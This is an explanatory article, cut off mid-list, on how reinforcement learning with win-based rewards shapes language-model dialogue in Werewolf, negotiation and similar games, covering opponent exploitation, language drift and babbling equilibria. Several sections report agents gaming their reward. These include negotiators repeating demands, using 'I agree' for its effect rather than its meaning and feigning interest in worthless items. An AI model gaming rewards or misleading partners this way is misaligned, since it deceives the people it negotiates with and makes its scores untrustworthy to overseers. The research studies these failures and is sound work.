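# Degenerate strategies and language drift in game dialogue trained by reinforcement learning

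## How a reward for winning changes what a model says

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did before a high reward. Researchers have used it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on games that people play by talking, such as haggling over a price, describing a hidden object to a partner, or finding the liar in a group. The rules of these games determine who won, so nobody has to grade the conversation.

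A model can win such a game without communicating well. It may stop sending messages, repeat a stock phrase, rely on the habits of the one opponent it trained against, or use words in ways no English speaker could follow. A *degenerate strategy* is a way of scoring well that depends on a quirk of the training set-up and fails once the other players change. These failures also make it harder to tell whether models trained on such games learn to deceive, since an empty or garbled message is easy to mistake for a lie.

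### A round of Werewolf

Many of the experiments use *social deduction games*, in which some players hide their role and the others try to identify them through talk and votes. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2024), Xu, Yu and colleagues built a text-only, seven-player version of Werewolf, a popular game of this kind. Two players are Werewolves, who know each other's roles. The other five (a Seer, a Doctor and three plain Villagers) know only their own role.

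The game starts at night. The Werewolves pick a victim, the Seer learns whether one player of her choice is a Werewolf, and the Doctor protects one player without knowing whom the Werewolves chose. In the morning the players learn who died. Suppose Carl died, and Ana, the Seer, learned that Fay is a Werewolf. The six survivors speak in turn. Ana can announce what she learned, which helps the village but makes her the obvious victim for the next night, or she can hint or keep quiet. Fay can deny being a Werewolf, or claim that she is the real Seer and Ana is a Werewolf. The plain Villagers have little besides these speeches to guide their votes. Then everyone votes, the player with the most votes leaves the game, and another night begins. The village wins when both Werewolves are gone, and the Werewolves win when they equal the remaining villagers in number.

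In Avalon, nobody leaves the game. Players vote on who goes on each mission, and hidden evil players can sabotage the missions. An evil Assassin can still win at the end by naming Merlin, a good player with secret knowledge. Among Us puts players on a map where crewmates do chores and an impostor kills them, so players can argue about things that somebody saw.

### From language model to player

A pretrained language model has learned from a very large body of text to give a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole message. So, given the game so far as text, the model already assigns a probability to everything Ana might say next. This makes the model a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible message or action a probability in each situation.

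In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) had a ready-made language model with 1.5 billion parameters play Among Us. Their version of the game gives each player its observations as text and accepts tokens as moves, so the model could play right away. However, crewmates running on it won less than a fifth of their games.

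Training adds a *terminal reward*, a single score at the end of the game. Sarkar and colleagues gave crewmates +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with some extra reward for finished chores. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, used 1 and 0 in their experiments on game outcomes. A *policy-gradient* method then turns the score into a change in the model:

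g = average of A · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here s is the situation (all the text the model has read so far), a is the message it sent, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave that message. Moving the model's parameters in the direction ∇ log π(a | s) makes the message more likely. A is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected. Training moves the parameters a small step along g, which makes the message more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

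In the simplest version, a village win gives every message Ana sent the same positive A. Her announcement about Fay becomes more probable, but so do an idle remark from the second day and her argument for voting out an innocent player. Over enough games, the effect on idle remarks should average out because they are as common in losses as in wins, though this averaging is slow and noisy when conversations are long.

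Two algorithms dominate this work, and they differ in how they estimate the expected reward. PPO (proximal policy optimization), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, usually trains a second estimator, the *critic*, alongside the policy to predict the final reward from the position so far. If the critic's estimate of the village's chance of winning rises from 0.3 before Ana speaks to 0.6 after the others hear her, her speech gets a positive advantage before the game is over. PPO also removes the incentive to change a message's probability by more than a set fraction in one update, typically 20 percent. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result got 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without any limit.

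GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without the critic. Shao and colleagues introduced it for mathematics problems in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model makes several attempts from the same starting point, and the group's average serves as the expectation:

A = (reward of this attempt − group average) / group standard deviation

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) played each deal of roles and seats eight times. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores 0, and the village wins two of the eight games. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so every message in the two won games gets an advantage of about +1.7, and every message in the six lost games gets about −0.6. If all eight games end the same way, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that deal.

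Zhang and colleagues chose GRPO because a critic would have to predict the behaviour of a whole table of players. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) chose PPO in *One Model, All Roles* because their model speaks for every player in the same conversation. Those players are not independent attempts at one task, so GRPO's group average over them would mean little.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

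Neither algorithm by itself keeps the model speaking English. The usual objective therefore has a second term:

J(π) = E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

J is the quantity that training tries to make large. E[R] is the expected reward, meaning the average of the score R over the games that the policy π plays. π₀ is the starting model, which stays frozen, and β is a weight that the researchers choose. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

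KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log( π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ) ]

The average is taken over the messages that π sends. If both models give every message the same probability, each ratio is 1, each logarithm is 0, and the penalty is 0. If the starting model would use a phrase once in a thousand times and the trained model uses it once in ten, the phrase contributes log 100, or about 4.6, each time it appears. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives the standard reason for the penalty, which is that it helps keep the model away from language that scores well but reads badly. The penalty is optional, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, leaves it out.

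For a single message, with the rest of the game held fixed, the best trade-off has an exact form. The probability of message a becomes proportional to π₀(a) · exp(R(a)/β), where R(a) is the average reward that follows it. Take β = 0.02 and a reward of 1 for winning. A phrase that lifts the chance of winning by five percentage points then ends up about twelve times as likely, relative to its rivals, as it was in the starting model. With β = 0.1 the factor is less than two. (Real runs stop short of this optimum and often rescale the reward, so the same β can be strict in one experiment and lax in another.)

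The KL penalty compares the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model assign to the same wording. A bland sentence such as "I agree with what everyone has said" is quite probable under the starting model, so it receives almost no penalty. The penalty can therefore keep a model's output close to English, but it does not encourage the model to say anything informative. How well it preserves the English depends heavily on the penalty's weight, β.

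### Who else plays

The effect of a message depends on who hears it, so the choice of the other players shapes what the model learns.

A *fixed opponent* is a model that does not change while the agent trains. In the main set-up of He and colleagues, the model in training (Qwen3-4B, a small open model) held one seat. Frozen copies of its starting version played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from Google, played the opposing team. Because none of the other players change, learning is stable, but the model in training can also learn to exploit any consistent pattern in how Gemma plays.

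In *self-play*, the model trains against current or earlier copies of itself. Jiang and colleagues had one model speak for all the Werewolf players, with a reward of 1 for the winning side and 0 for the losers. The opponents improve as the model does, so a degenerate strategy should stop winning once the copies learn to counter it. But if none of the players is frozen, they can all drift from the original use of words.

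A whole team can also train together against a fixed opponent, with one policy in all of the team's seats. Teammates can then adapt to each other, which helps them coordinate and also lets them settle on a *private convention*, a signal that works only among agents trained together because they share an arbitrary rule for what it means.

Training often mixes different kinds of agents. Sarkar and colleagues alternated between training crewmates and training impostors, and kept one crewmate frozen throughout. Xu and colleagues trained against a population of past versions of the policy and agents with fixed playing styles.

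He and colleagues compared the three basic arrangements from the same starting model, which won 56.7% of its games against Gemma on the three games used for training. All three arrangements reached roughly 68% within 60 updates, even though self-play never trained against Gemma. Self-play collapsed near update 90, with messages running to the length limit, and restarting it did not help. After 180 updates, the single trained seat and the whole team performed about equally on the training games (81.1% and 80.3%). On three games not used in training, the single seat reached 54.4%, while the whole team levelled off near 47%.

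The stability result looks solid, since all twelve single-seat runs finished without a collapse. The lead on unfamiliar games is less certain, because a rerun of the same single-seat recipe was at 38.1% after 180 updates, slightly below the starting model.

### What the reward leaves out

In all of these arrangements, the terminal reward depends on who won. Votes, kills and missions decide the winner, and a speech affects them only through how the players who hear it react. Suppose Ana's plain accusation and a string of gibberish containing Fay's name would lead the others to cast the same votes. The expected reward is then the same for both, and only the KL term favours the accusation.

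When teammates listen and reason, a true and specific speech often wins. In the main run of He and colleagues, the share of the Seer's speeches that disclosed an inspection rose from 35% to 63%, and the majority side voted for a hidden player more often. Zhang and colleagues got worse results in Werewolf with a reward for outcomes alone. The average reward climbed to about 0.88 during training but ended near 0.38. The two set-ups differ in many ways (for example, He and colleagues' model had first imitated the turns of winning players), so comparing them does not show what caused the different results. The comparison does suggest that a reward for winning can produce good conversation but does not guarantee it. Three failures can occur instead.

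An *uninformative message* gives the listener no reason to change any belief about the speaker's role, knowledge or plans. For example, "we should all be careful" is uninformative if the Seer and the Werewolf would both say it in the same circumstances. A reward for winning allows such messages whenever talk has little effect on the vote, and it favours saying nothing if speaking draws suspicion.

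A strategy can also work against only one opponent. If that opponent always believes the first player to claim to be the Seer, claiming first wins games. The update strengthens this habit just as it would strengthen a good argument, because both receive the same reward for winning. The difference doesn't show in the training score, but it does when the model plays against someone else.

*Language drift* occurs when a model's messages move away from the grammar, meaning or usage of the human language it started with. It can happen because the listeners ignore the words, or because they have changed along with the speaker, so that a word with a new and arbitrary use still produces the right votes. Drift is a separate fault from emptiness, since nonsense tokens can carry a precise instruction to a teammate who shares the code, while a fluent English sentence can carry no information.

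## Strategies that beat only the training opponent

When a model trains against a fixed opponent, the opponent's habits never change, so in every situation some message or move does best against them on average. A policy that always picks it is a *best reply* to that opponent, and policy-gradient training pushes the model towards one. A best reply may look like skilled play, but since it only has to work on one opponent, it may also be something no competent player would try.

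### Best replies and exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors makes the difference easy to calculate. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Against a fixed opponent that plays Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each, Paper earns an average of 0.25 a round, Rock 0 and Scissors −0.25. The best reply is therefore to play Paper every time, but a player who does this loses every round to an opponent who notices and switches to Scissors.

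*Exploitability* measures that weakness. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other side's loss, it is

exploitability(π) = v − min over σ of u(π, σ)

Here u(π, σ) is the average score of the policy π against the opponent σ, the minimum is taken over all possible opponents, and v is the value of the game, the average score that perfect play guarantees. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0. Choosing each move a third of the time scores an average of 0 against every opponent, so its exploitability is 0, while always choosing Paper has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible. If a model started with the even mixture and learned to always choose Paper by training against the opponent that favors Rock, its training score would rise from 0 to 0.25 and its exploitability from 0 to 1.

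The KL penalty does little to prevent this unless its weight is large. With β = 0.1 and the even mixture as the starting model, the policy with the best trade-off between reward and penalty still plays Paper about 92% of the time, and an opponent who switches to Scissors wins about 0.84 a round. Training against a perfect opponent doesn't solve the problem either, because every policy scores exactly 0 against the even mixture. "Always Rock" is therefore also a best reply, and training doesn't push the model away from it.

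Language models have biases of this kind. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 play 100 games of rock-paper-scissors, prompting it to reason about the game's Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone) before choosing a move. In all 100 games the model correctly concluded that it should pick each move with equal probability, but its choices still clearly favoured Rock. An opponent who always plays Paper would therefore beat it on average. Xu and colleagues attribute this bias to the model's pretraining data.

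A language model that serves as a fixed opponent has biases that the trainee can exploit, and the trainee starts with biases of its own. For Werewolf, Xu and colleagues had the language model propose several strategically different messages or moves, and trained a small separate network to choose among them. Choosing uniformly at random would already make the agent harder to predict, but the best probabilities are seldom equal, so the network was meant to learn them.

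Nobody can compute the exploitability of a policy that converses freely, because that requires finding the minimum over every possible opponent. Researchers can train one opponent to beat the policy, which gives a lower bound on its exploitability, or they can test the policy against players that weren't part of its training. The formula is also less useful in bargaining, because an opponent who refuses every deal leaves any negotiator with zero, though that opponent gets zero too. A more useful measure there is how well the policy does with partners who want a deal but behave differently from the training partner.

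### The negotiator that people walked away from

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) ran that test at Facebook. Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls, and must agree how to divide it by chatting. Each player has a private value for each type of item, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. The values always overlap enough that the players cannot both get 10. When one player signals that they have a deal, each separately enters what was agreed. If the two entries conflict, both score 0. After ten turns the players may also give up, in which case both score 0.

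The researchers collected 5,808 dialogues between people recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who reached agreement 80.1% of the time and averaged 6.0 points. They then trained a small neural network to imitate these dialogues. This supervised model wrote fluent messages but compromised too easily.

For reinforcement learning, one copy of the supervised model negotiated against a frozen copy and learned from its own score. Lewis and colleagues had tried updating both copies, but the language diverged from human language. To limit this further, they followed every four reinforcement-learning updates with one update on the human dialogues.

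They also tested a planning method that leaves the model unchanged. Before each turn, the agent drafts ten candidate messages, simulates five complete continuations of the conversation for each (called *rollouts*), and sends the message with the highest average reward. An agent can use rollouts with or without the extra training, so the experiment separates the effects of planning and training. The scores below count failed negotiations as 0.

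| Agent | Score against the supervised model | Deals reached | Score against people | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| With rollouts | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score from 5.4 to 7.1 against the partner model it had trained with, but lowered it from 4.7 to 4.3 against people. A 0.4-point drop is weak evidence by itself, but the same pattern appeared among agents that used rollouts. Adding reinforcement learning to those agents raised their score against the model from 7.3 to 8.3 and lowered it against people from 5.2 to 4.6. Rollouts without reinforcement learning improved the score against both the model and people.

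The trained agent scored lower with people because it reached fewer deals, 67.3% of the time compared with 76.5% for the supervised model. When it did reach a deal, it averaged 6.4 points, slightly more than the supervised model's 6.2, but this didn't make up for the missed deals. The people also scored lower overall, with their average falling from 5.8 to 5.0.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that agents trained by reinforcement learning outperformed supervised ones in negotiations with humans. These agents did earn more points per completed deal, and the one that combined reinforcement learning with rollouts outscored its human partners by 4.6 to 4.2. But the training maximised a score that counts a failed negotiation as 0, and on that score neither agent trained by reinforcement learning did better with people than the plain supervised model.

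In the transcripts, the agents trained or steered by reward tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. Suppose an agent can accept 6 points now or repeat a demand worth 8, and the partner will either give in or leave. Repeating the demand earns more on average if the partner gives in more than three times in four. The supervised model conceded easily and hardly ever let a deal fail, so holding out was close to the best strategy against it. But people often took 0 points rather than give in. The researchers had told them that their partners were human, and few seemed to notice otherwise, so they weren't refusing because the partner was a machine.

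The same explanation fits another habit of the agent with both methods. It often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. In the human dialogues, messages that start with "I agree" usually come near the end, and partners rarely keep haggling after them. A model that imitates those dialogues learns this pattern, so the words made it more likely to accept whatever followed, and the agent learned to use them for that effect rather than for their meaning.

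(The paper became better known for its claim that the agents learned to deceive, by feigning interest in items that were worthless to them.)

Freezing the partner preserved the language, as intended. All the agents could still hold a conversation with people, and the trained model predicted human messages only slightly less well than the supervised one. But the frozen partner also had fixed weaknesses, and the agent had thousands of simulated conversations in which to find them.

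### Larger models against fixed opponents

Recent work on dialogue suggests that large pretrained models can also learn strategies that beat only their training opponent, despite having read far more about bargaining than the negotiators of 2017, which were tiny networks that had learned all their English from one dataset. *IB-RL* (2026) covers negotiation, persuasion and sales, and compares agents trained against a frozen counterpart with agents whose counterpart trains alongside them. The test counterparts shared no parameters, prompts or reward rules with any of the training systems. Agents trained against a frozen counterpart exploited its regularities and did substantially worse with the new counterparts, while agents trained against a changing counterpart did as well with the new ones as with the one they trained with.

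The size of the gap can depend on how predictable the opponent is. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a language model trained with GRPO on a hide-and-seek game scored +38.3 as seeker and +33.4 as hider against a simple scripted opponent that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones. It roughly broke even against a scripted opponent that models how the other player learns, and scored −8.6 as seeker and −17.5 as hider against GPT-5.4. Testing only against the simple script would have made the model look strong. Each figure comes from only 20 matches, and the model learned from recorded games, so the results illustrate the problem but don't establish how common it is.

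Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *MARSHAL*. They trained Qwen3-4B by self-play on small text-based games, then repeated the training against a fixed expert. The tic-tac-toe expert was a search program that simulates 100 continuations before each move. The expert for Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, played the exact Nash equilibrium policy. Scores run from 0, the worst observed performance, to 100, the theoretical best.

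In tic-tac-toe, the model trained against the fixed expert scored 88.0 when moving first, and the self-play model scored 75.3. This comparison favours the fixed-opponent model because the tests used the same search program it had trained against, along with a stronger version. The self-play model did better on Connect Four, a larger game with a similar idea, scoring 30.7 against 20.4 for the fixed-opponent model. It also did better in a simplified version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, scoring 29.8 against 12.2. Poker results were mixed, and the fixed-opponent model did better in some seats.

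The failure was starker in Kuhn poker. The model trained against the equilibrium policy scored 76.2 in the first seat, slightly below the 79.0 from self-play, and exactly 0 on all the other games. Yuan and colleagues call this strategic mode collapse. The zeros could also mean that the model had stopped producing legal moves in unfamiliar games, rather than playing them badly. Whatever the cause, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.2 did not prevent the failure. Training against an unbeatable opponent did not prevent it either because, as in rock-paper-scissors, several moves are often equally good against an equilibrium opponent, including some that another player could punish.

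The ablation has two limits as evidence about conversation. It tests whether skill transfers to other games, and an agent could do well on that test while remaining easy to beat at the game it trained on. The games also contain little open dialogue. The model reasons in text, but the other player sees a mark on a grid, a bet, or, in Hanabi, a restricted hint about a card's colour or number, so players have no way to repeat a demand or say "I agree" without meaning it.

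### Persuading a listener that never plays

Social deduction games have open dialogue, and one experiment on them comes close to a pure case of training against a listener. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) treats each speech as a move in a Stackelberg game, in which a leader acts first and chooses an action based on the follower's likely response. The speaker is the leader, and the next player to speak is the follower.

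Their agent has two parts. A strong commercial model drafts a speech and also writes three replies it would like to hear from the next player and three it would not. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then rewrites the draft to be more persuasive. Reinforcement learning trains only this rewriter, with GRPO, and the reward for a rewritten speech u is

R(u) = Σ log P(wanted reply | u) − Σ log P(unwanted reply | u)

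Each sum runs over three replies. P is the probability that a listener model assigns to the reply after reading the game so far and the speech. The listener is a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which stands in for the real follower because commercial models don't provide these probabilities. It never takes part in a game, and the reward does not depend on who wins.

The rewriter's gains carried over to listeners other than the one used in training, although the training method seemed likely to cause overfitting. Any wording that shifted the training listener's predictions earned reward, whether or not it would sway anyone else. In 500 Werewolf matches with mixed tables of agents, all running on Gemini-2.5-Flash, adding the rewriter to a standard agent raised its win rate from 35.0% to 39.7%. In Avalon, the same addition raised it from 48.7% to 56.4%. When every villager used the rewriter,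 the village won 52% of 50 Werewolf games, up from 18%. With an untrained copy of the rewriting model, told to make the speeches more persuasive, the village won 22%, so most of the improvement came from the training.

The team then paired the rewriter, without further training, with GPT-5 and with Qwen3-14B, neither of which had supplied any training data, and found gains with both. They also report gains in games with 16 human players. As a side effect, the speeches grew longer.

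A few differences probably help explain why these speeches transferred when the Facebook negotiator's demands did not, though the set-ups differ in too many ways for a firm answer. The draft came from a capable model that never trained against the listener, and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 discouraged the rewriter from straying far from its usual wording. The listener was a large model whose reactions to an argument probably resemble those of other large models far more than the 2017 imitator resembled a human haggler. The rules also differ, since a Werewolf player who finds a speech pushy cannot walk away and leave everyone with zero points, as a human negotiator could.

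Transfer from one language model to another is limited evidence, because models trained on similar text may share biases. A speech that exploits a shared bias would pass every test that uses only language models as listeners. For example, if several models lean towards Rock, always playing Paper beats them all. The games with human players reduce this risk, but they involved only 16 people. No one trained an opponent specifically to resist or punish the rewritten speeches, so their exploitability remains unknown.

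### What self-play repairs

In self-play, copies of an agent learn to counter each other's habits. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, if training settles at a point where neither copy can improve, the copies have reached an equilibrium with zero exploitability.

Training may not converge. A rock-paper-scissors player that trains only against its latest copy can move from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock, improving against the current opponent at every step without getting better overall. Keeping older copies in the pool of opponents dampens the cycle, because a move that beats only the newest copy then earns less reward.

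*A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Kujur, 2026) shows both the pressure that self-play applies and a problem it cannot repair. The main experiment uses Kuhn poker, where each player stakes one chip and holds one of three cards. Halfway through training, Kujur removed the first player's option to bet or call, so that player had to check and then fold if the opponent bet. The opponent's best reply is to bet every time, which wins one chip per hand.

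The self-play opponent found this reply within about four hands. The restricted player's average result fell from −0.041 to −0.926 chips a hand, and would have reached −1 without the random moves that the learning method keeps making. Against a fixed equilibrium opponent, the same player lost only 0.228 chips a hand. That opponent had never trained to punish a player who always folds, so testing against it understated the weakness by about three quarters. When Kujur left the player one real decision, whether to call or fold after a bet, the result was −0.065, close to normal play.

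A population of opponents reduced the damage, to −0.418 with five policies, but did not remove it. The reported figures worsen as the population grows, from −0.275 with three policies to −0.598 with fifteen, although Kujur writes that larger populations help steadily. Larger populations may do worse because they are more likely to contain an opponent that has learned to bet every time.

These games are tiny and involve no conversation, and the experimenter removed the player's choices by hand. A language model can also lose choices through training, when one phrase becomes so probable that the alternatives almost never appear. Self-play would then reveal the weakness without giving the model anything else to say. Liar's Dice, one of the other games, is closer to speech because players make claims about hidden dice and challenge each other's claims. A player that could no longer make claims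 but could still choose when to challenge did about as well as usual, at −0.032. A player forced to make the lowest legal move every time fell to −0.524. Having some choice that could depend on its private information protected the player, even when it could make no claims.

In Kujur's experiments, restoring the missing actions undid the collapse in about four hands. There is little reason to expect the same of a language model. Restarting the collapsed self-play run of He and colleagues did not fix it. *SPIRAL* (2025), which trained a language model by self-play on simple games, reports a different kind of collapse. The two roles in a game can have very different expected rewards, and when training did not keep a separate baseline, or expected reward, for each role, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and produced little more than a move such as "bet". Its score on general reasoning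 tests dropped from 44% to 40%. Training stayed stable with separate baselines, so the failure came from how the method calculated the advantage and was not inevitable in self-play.

Pooling policies from several self-play runs may not provide varied opponents, because the runs may all learn the same thing. In *PopGen* (2026), simulated agents had to meet at one of four landmarks, and each of five experiments trained four policies from different random starts. Only one experiment produced policies that together used all four landmarks. In another, all four policies settled on the western landmark, so an agent trained with that pool would encounter only one choice of meeting place.

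The guarantee about equilibria also covers only games in which the players' interests are strictly opposed. Negotiators both benefit from a deal, and teammates in Werewolf win or lose together. In such games, two copies of an agent can settle on any arrangement that works for them, even one no outsider would understand, and neither gains by changing its own strategy alone. Lewis and colleagues ran into this problem before they froze the partner. When both negotiators were free to learn, nothing in the training kept their language close to the human dialogue they had learned from.

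## Silence and stock phrases

Two agents free to settle on any arrangement can settle on one in which neither tells the other anything. This can be stable because a speaker gains nothing by being clear when the listener ignores the message, and a listener gains nothing by paying attention when the message doesn't depend on what the speaker knows.

### Talk that nobody has a reason to heed

Economists call a message *cheap talk* when sending it carries no penalty. According to *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review of research on how artificial agents come to communicate, cheap talk also doesn't commit the speaker to any later action. Nearly every speech in Werewolf is cheap talk.

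A small game shows how players can get stuck on a stock phrase. A coin lies under the left or the right of two cups, with equal probability, and only the sender sees which. She says "left" or "right", and then the receiver picks a cup. Both earn 1 if he finds the coin and 0 if he doesn't. If she tells the truth and he believes her, both earn 1 every time. If she always says "left" and he ignores her, both earn 0.5 on average. Neither can then do better by changing alone, because he would still ignore her if she told the truth, and he would learn nothing by listening while she always says "left".

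This second arrangement is a *babbling equilibrium*. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that every cheap-talk game has one, even when honest talk would leave everybody better off. When one player's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium gives both players exactly what babbling gives them. If the sender earns 1 when the receiver guesses the coin wrong, she will lie to a receiver who believes her, he will learn to do the opposite of what she says, and she will then switch to the truth. Their play can settle only where her words don't help him guess.

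Most conversations lie between these extremes, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a speaker can credibly say in them. Suppose the sender knows a number, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the receiver has to guess it. He wants the guess to be exact, while she wants it to be 0.1 too high. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual guess and the one they wanted. She can't credibly report the number itself, because if he believed her, she would be tempted to add 0.1. She can credibly say whether it is below or above 0.3. After "below" he guesses 0.15, and after "above" he guesses 0.65. A sender who sees exactly 0.3 wants a guess of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so she doesn't care which message she sends. A sender with a lower number prefers to say "below", and one with a higher number prefers "above". No equilibrium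 of this game conveys more than that one distinction. If she wants the guess to be 0.25 too high or more, the only equilibrium is babbling.

In Werewolf the two sides have opposed interests, but Ana, the Seer, shares hers with the Villagers who listen to her, so informative talk is possible. However, the Villagers don't know whether a speaker is the Seer or a Werewolf, and Fay, a Werewolf, can copy any sentence that Ana can say. Training can also get stuck at babbling even where something better exists, because neither the speaker nor the listener gains anything by changing alone.

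Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, saw this happen in a game much like the one Lewis and colleagues used. Two small neural networks that knew no human language divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each network had its own hidden values for the items. One channel carried proposed divisions, which became binding if the partner accepted, and the other carried strings of arbitrary symbols. When only the symbol channel was open, each network still chose a proposal every turn, but its partner couldn't see it. In self-interested pairs, each network earned its own score, while in *prosocial* pairs both earned the sum of the two scores.

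(An early version of the game had its own degenerate strategy. With exactly ten turns, the first agent could wait until the last moment and make a lopsided offer that its partner had to accept or get nothing. The researchers removed the incentive by varying the number of turns at random between four and ten.)

Self-interested agents with only the symbol channel mostly sent messages that repeated one symbol, regardless of the item pool. They achieved 75% of the best possible joint reward, compared with 77% for self-interested agents with no communication. Prosocial agents reached 99% with symbols and 95% without. To test whether the symbols had meaning, Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the agents' hidden values from the messages and the item pool. A classifier that saw neither was 20% accurate. For self-interested pairs, accuracy was 21% for the first agent's values and 25%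 for the second's. For prosocial pairs, it was 26% and 81%, so the second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener.

The result agrees with the theory about conflicting interests, but two details complicate it. Prosocial agents with both channels open achieved only 92%, less than with no communication. Cao and colleagues suspect that the proposals, which had a meaning from the start, led the agents to a mediocre solution that they never left during training. The self-interested agents also had no memory of earlier games, so they couldn't punish a partner whose words and proposals disagreed. The researchers think repeated play might have made talk useful. The review reports similar failures of cheap talk among self-interested agents in other games.

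When training starts from a pretrained language model, the listeners already respond to English, so a clear accusation shifts votes from the first game. A frozen listener will keep responding the same way however often speakers mislead it. Such training might therefore end in babbling rather than start there, mainly when the listeners are also learning. Babbling can't explain why a language model would stop making sense while its listeners still respond to meaningful messages.

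### One score for a whole conversation

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose the village wins half its games, and one of Ana's habitual remarks lowers its chance of winning from 50% to 45%. In 100 games that contain the remark, the village should win about 45 and lose about 55. If a win counts 1, a loss counts 0 and training expects 0.5, then each win pushes the probability of the remark up by 0.5 units and each loss pushes it down by 0.5. The total is

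45 × 0.5 − 55 × 0.5 = −5

The push has the right direction. But the number of wins in 100 such games varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.45 × 0.55), or about 5, and the total varies by the same amount. After 100 games the harm done by the remark therefore equals one standard error, and about one time in seven the games will have made a bad remark more likely. For an effect of size d on a win rate near one half, the number of games needed to reach one standard error is

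n ≈ 0.25 / d²

An effect of two points equals one standard error after 625 games, and an effect of one point does after 2,500. For the effect to equal two standard errors, four times as many games are needed. GRPO might use eight games per deal, which gives a standard error of about 18 points, more than three times the harm in the example.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the 50% win rate is known exactly and that the same remark appears in every game. A model rarely repeats a message word for word, so it has to learn from similar remarks, and dozens of other messages share the same score. A large run can still average out the noise for messages that strongly affect the result, but small faults of style, which change the chance of winning by a fraction of a percentage point, get almost no correction.

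Jiang and colleagues trained small Qwen models on Werewolf through self-play, where one model speaks for every player. The models often repeated the game's instructions, mixed several languages in one speech, or copied what other players had said. The researchers attribute this to the terminal reward, which gives a poor turn a high advantage whenever the game happens to end well. They add that having two opposed teams makes the problem worse, because one team always wins and earns a reward of 1, even if every player talks nonsense. Nonsense would usually lose to a competent fixed opponent, but self-play removes that safeguard.

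They used three countermeasures together:

- Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated good games, such as ones played by human experts.
- GPT-5 checked every turn during training. It asked whether the speech was natural for a player, contained at least some reasoning, followed the required format, and avoided the known faults. A turn that failed got a reward of zero, even if its side went on to win.
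- The researchers stopped a run when many turns were failing the check, when the model was plainly exploiting the reward, or when its word choices kept getting more random.

The second measure needs a method that can assign credit turn by turn. Jiang and colleagues spread the final score backwards over the conversation's turns, then spread each turn's share over its tokens. A failed check can therefore cancel the credit for a single speech without changing the credit for the rest of the game.

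According to the paper, training without these measures fails easily and produces little of value. The paper doesn't separate the effects of the three, so its results don't show whether the filter or the imitation helped more. The filter only checks whether a speech reads like Werewolf and contains some reasoning, so a fluent speech can pass without revealing anything its speaker knows.

Training on outcome rewards can also produce little improvement even when the opponents are fixed. Zhang and colleagues trained one player this way in each of six social deduction games, while fixed pretrained models played everyone else. In Werewolf, as described above, the average reward rose and then fell back. In Avalon, it rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. In One Night Werewolf, a short version with a single vote, it ended close to where it began. In Spyfall, a game of questions and answers, it stayed fairly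 flat and ended around 0.50. In the murder-mystery game Deception, it reached 0.75 before returning to 0.50. The final reward was highest in Secret Hitler, near 0.63. Players in that game elect governments and pass policies, which keeps producing public evidence about who is on which side.

The same researchers also rewarded models only for reading part of an Avalon game and identifying each player's team. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 0.55 to 0.78, and three other models for which they report completed runs also improved. So the models could learn to identify teams when the reward depended on that alone. This fits the explanation in terms of credit, although judging a transcript is also easier than playing a whole game.

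### When one phrase is enough

Noise explains why training fails to remove bad messages, but not why a model should converge on one sentence. That happens only if the sentence works well enough that no other is worth trying.

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, produced some of the clearest examples. They took real advertisements from the website Craigslist and collected 6,682 conversations in which one person played the seller and another the buyer. Both saw the listed price, and the buyer also had a private target price. The researchers trained models to imitate these conversations and then continued with reinforcement learning against a frozen imitator, using one of three rewards:

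- *Utility* depended on the final price. An agent got 1 for its own target price (for a seller, the listed price) and 0 for the price halfway between the two sides' targets.
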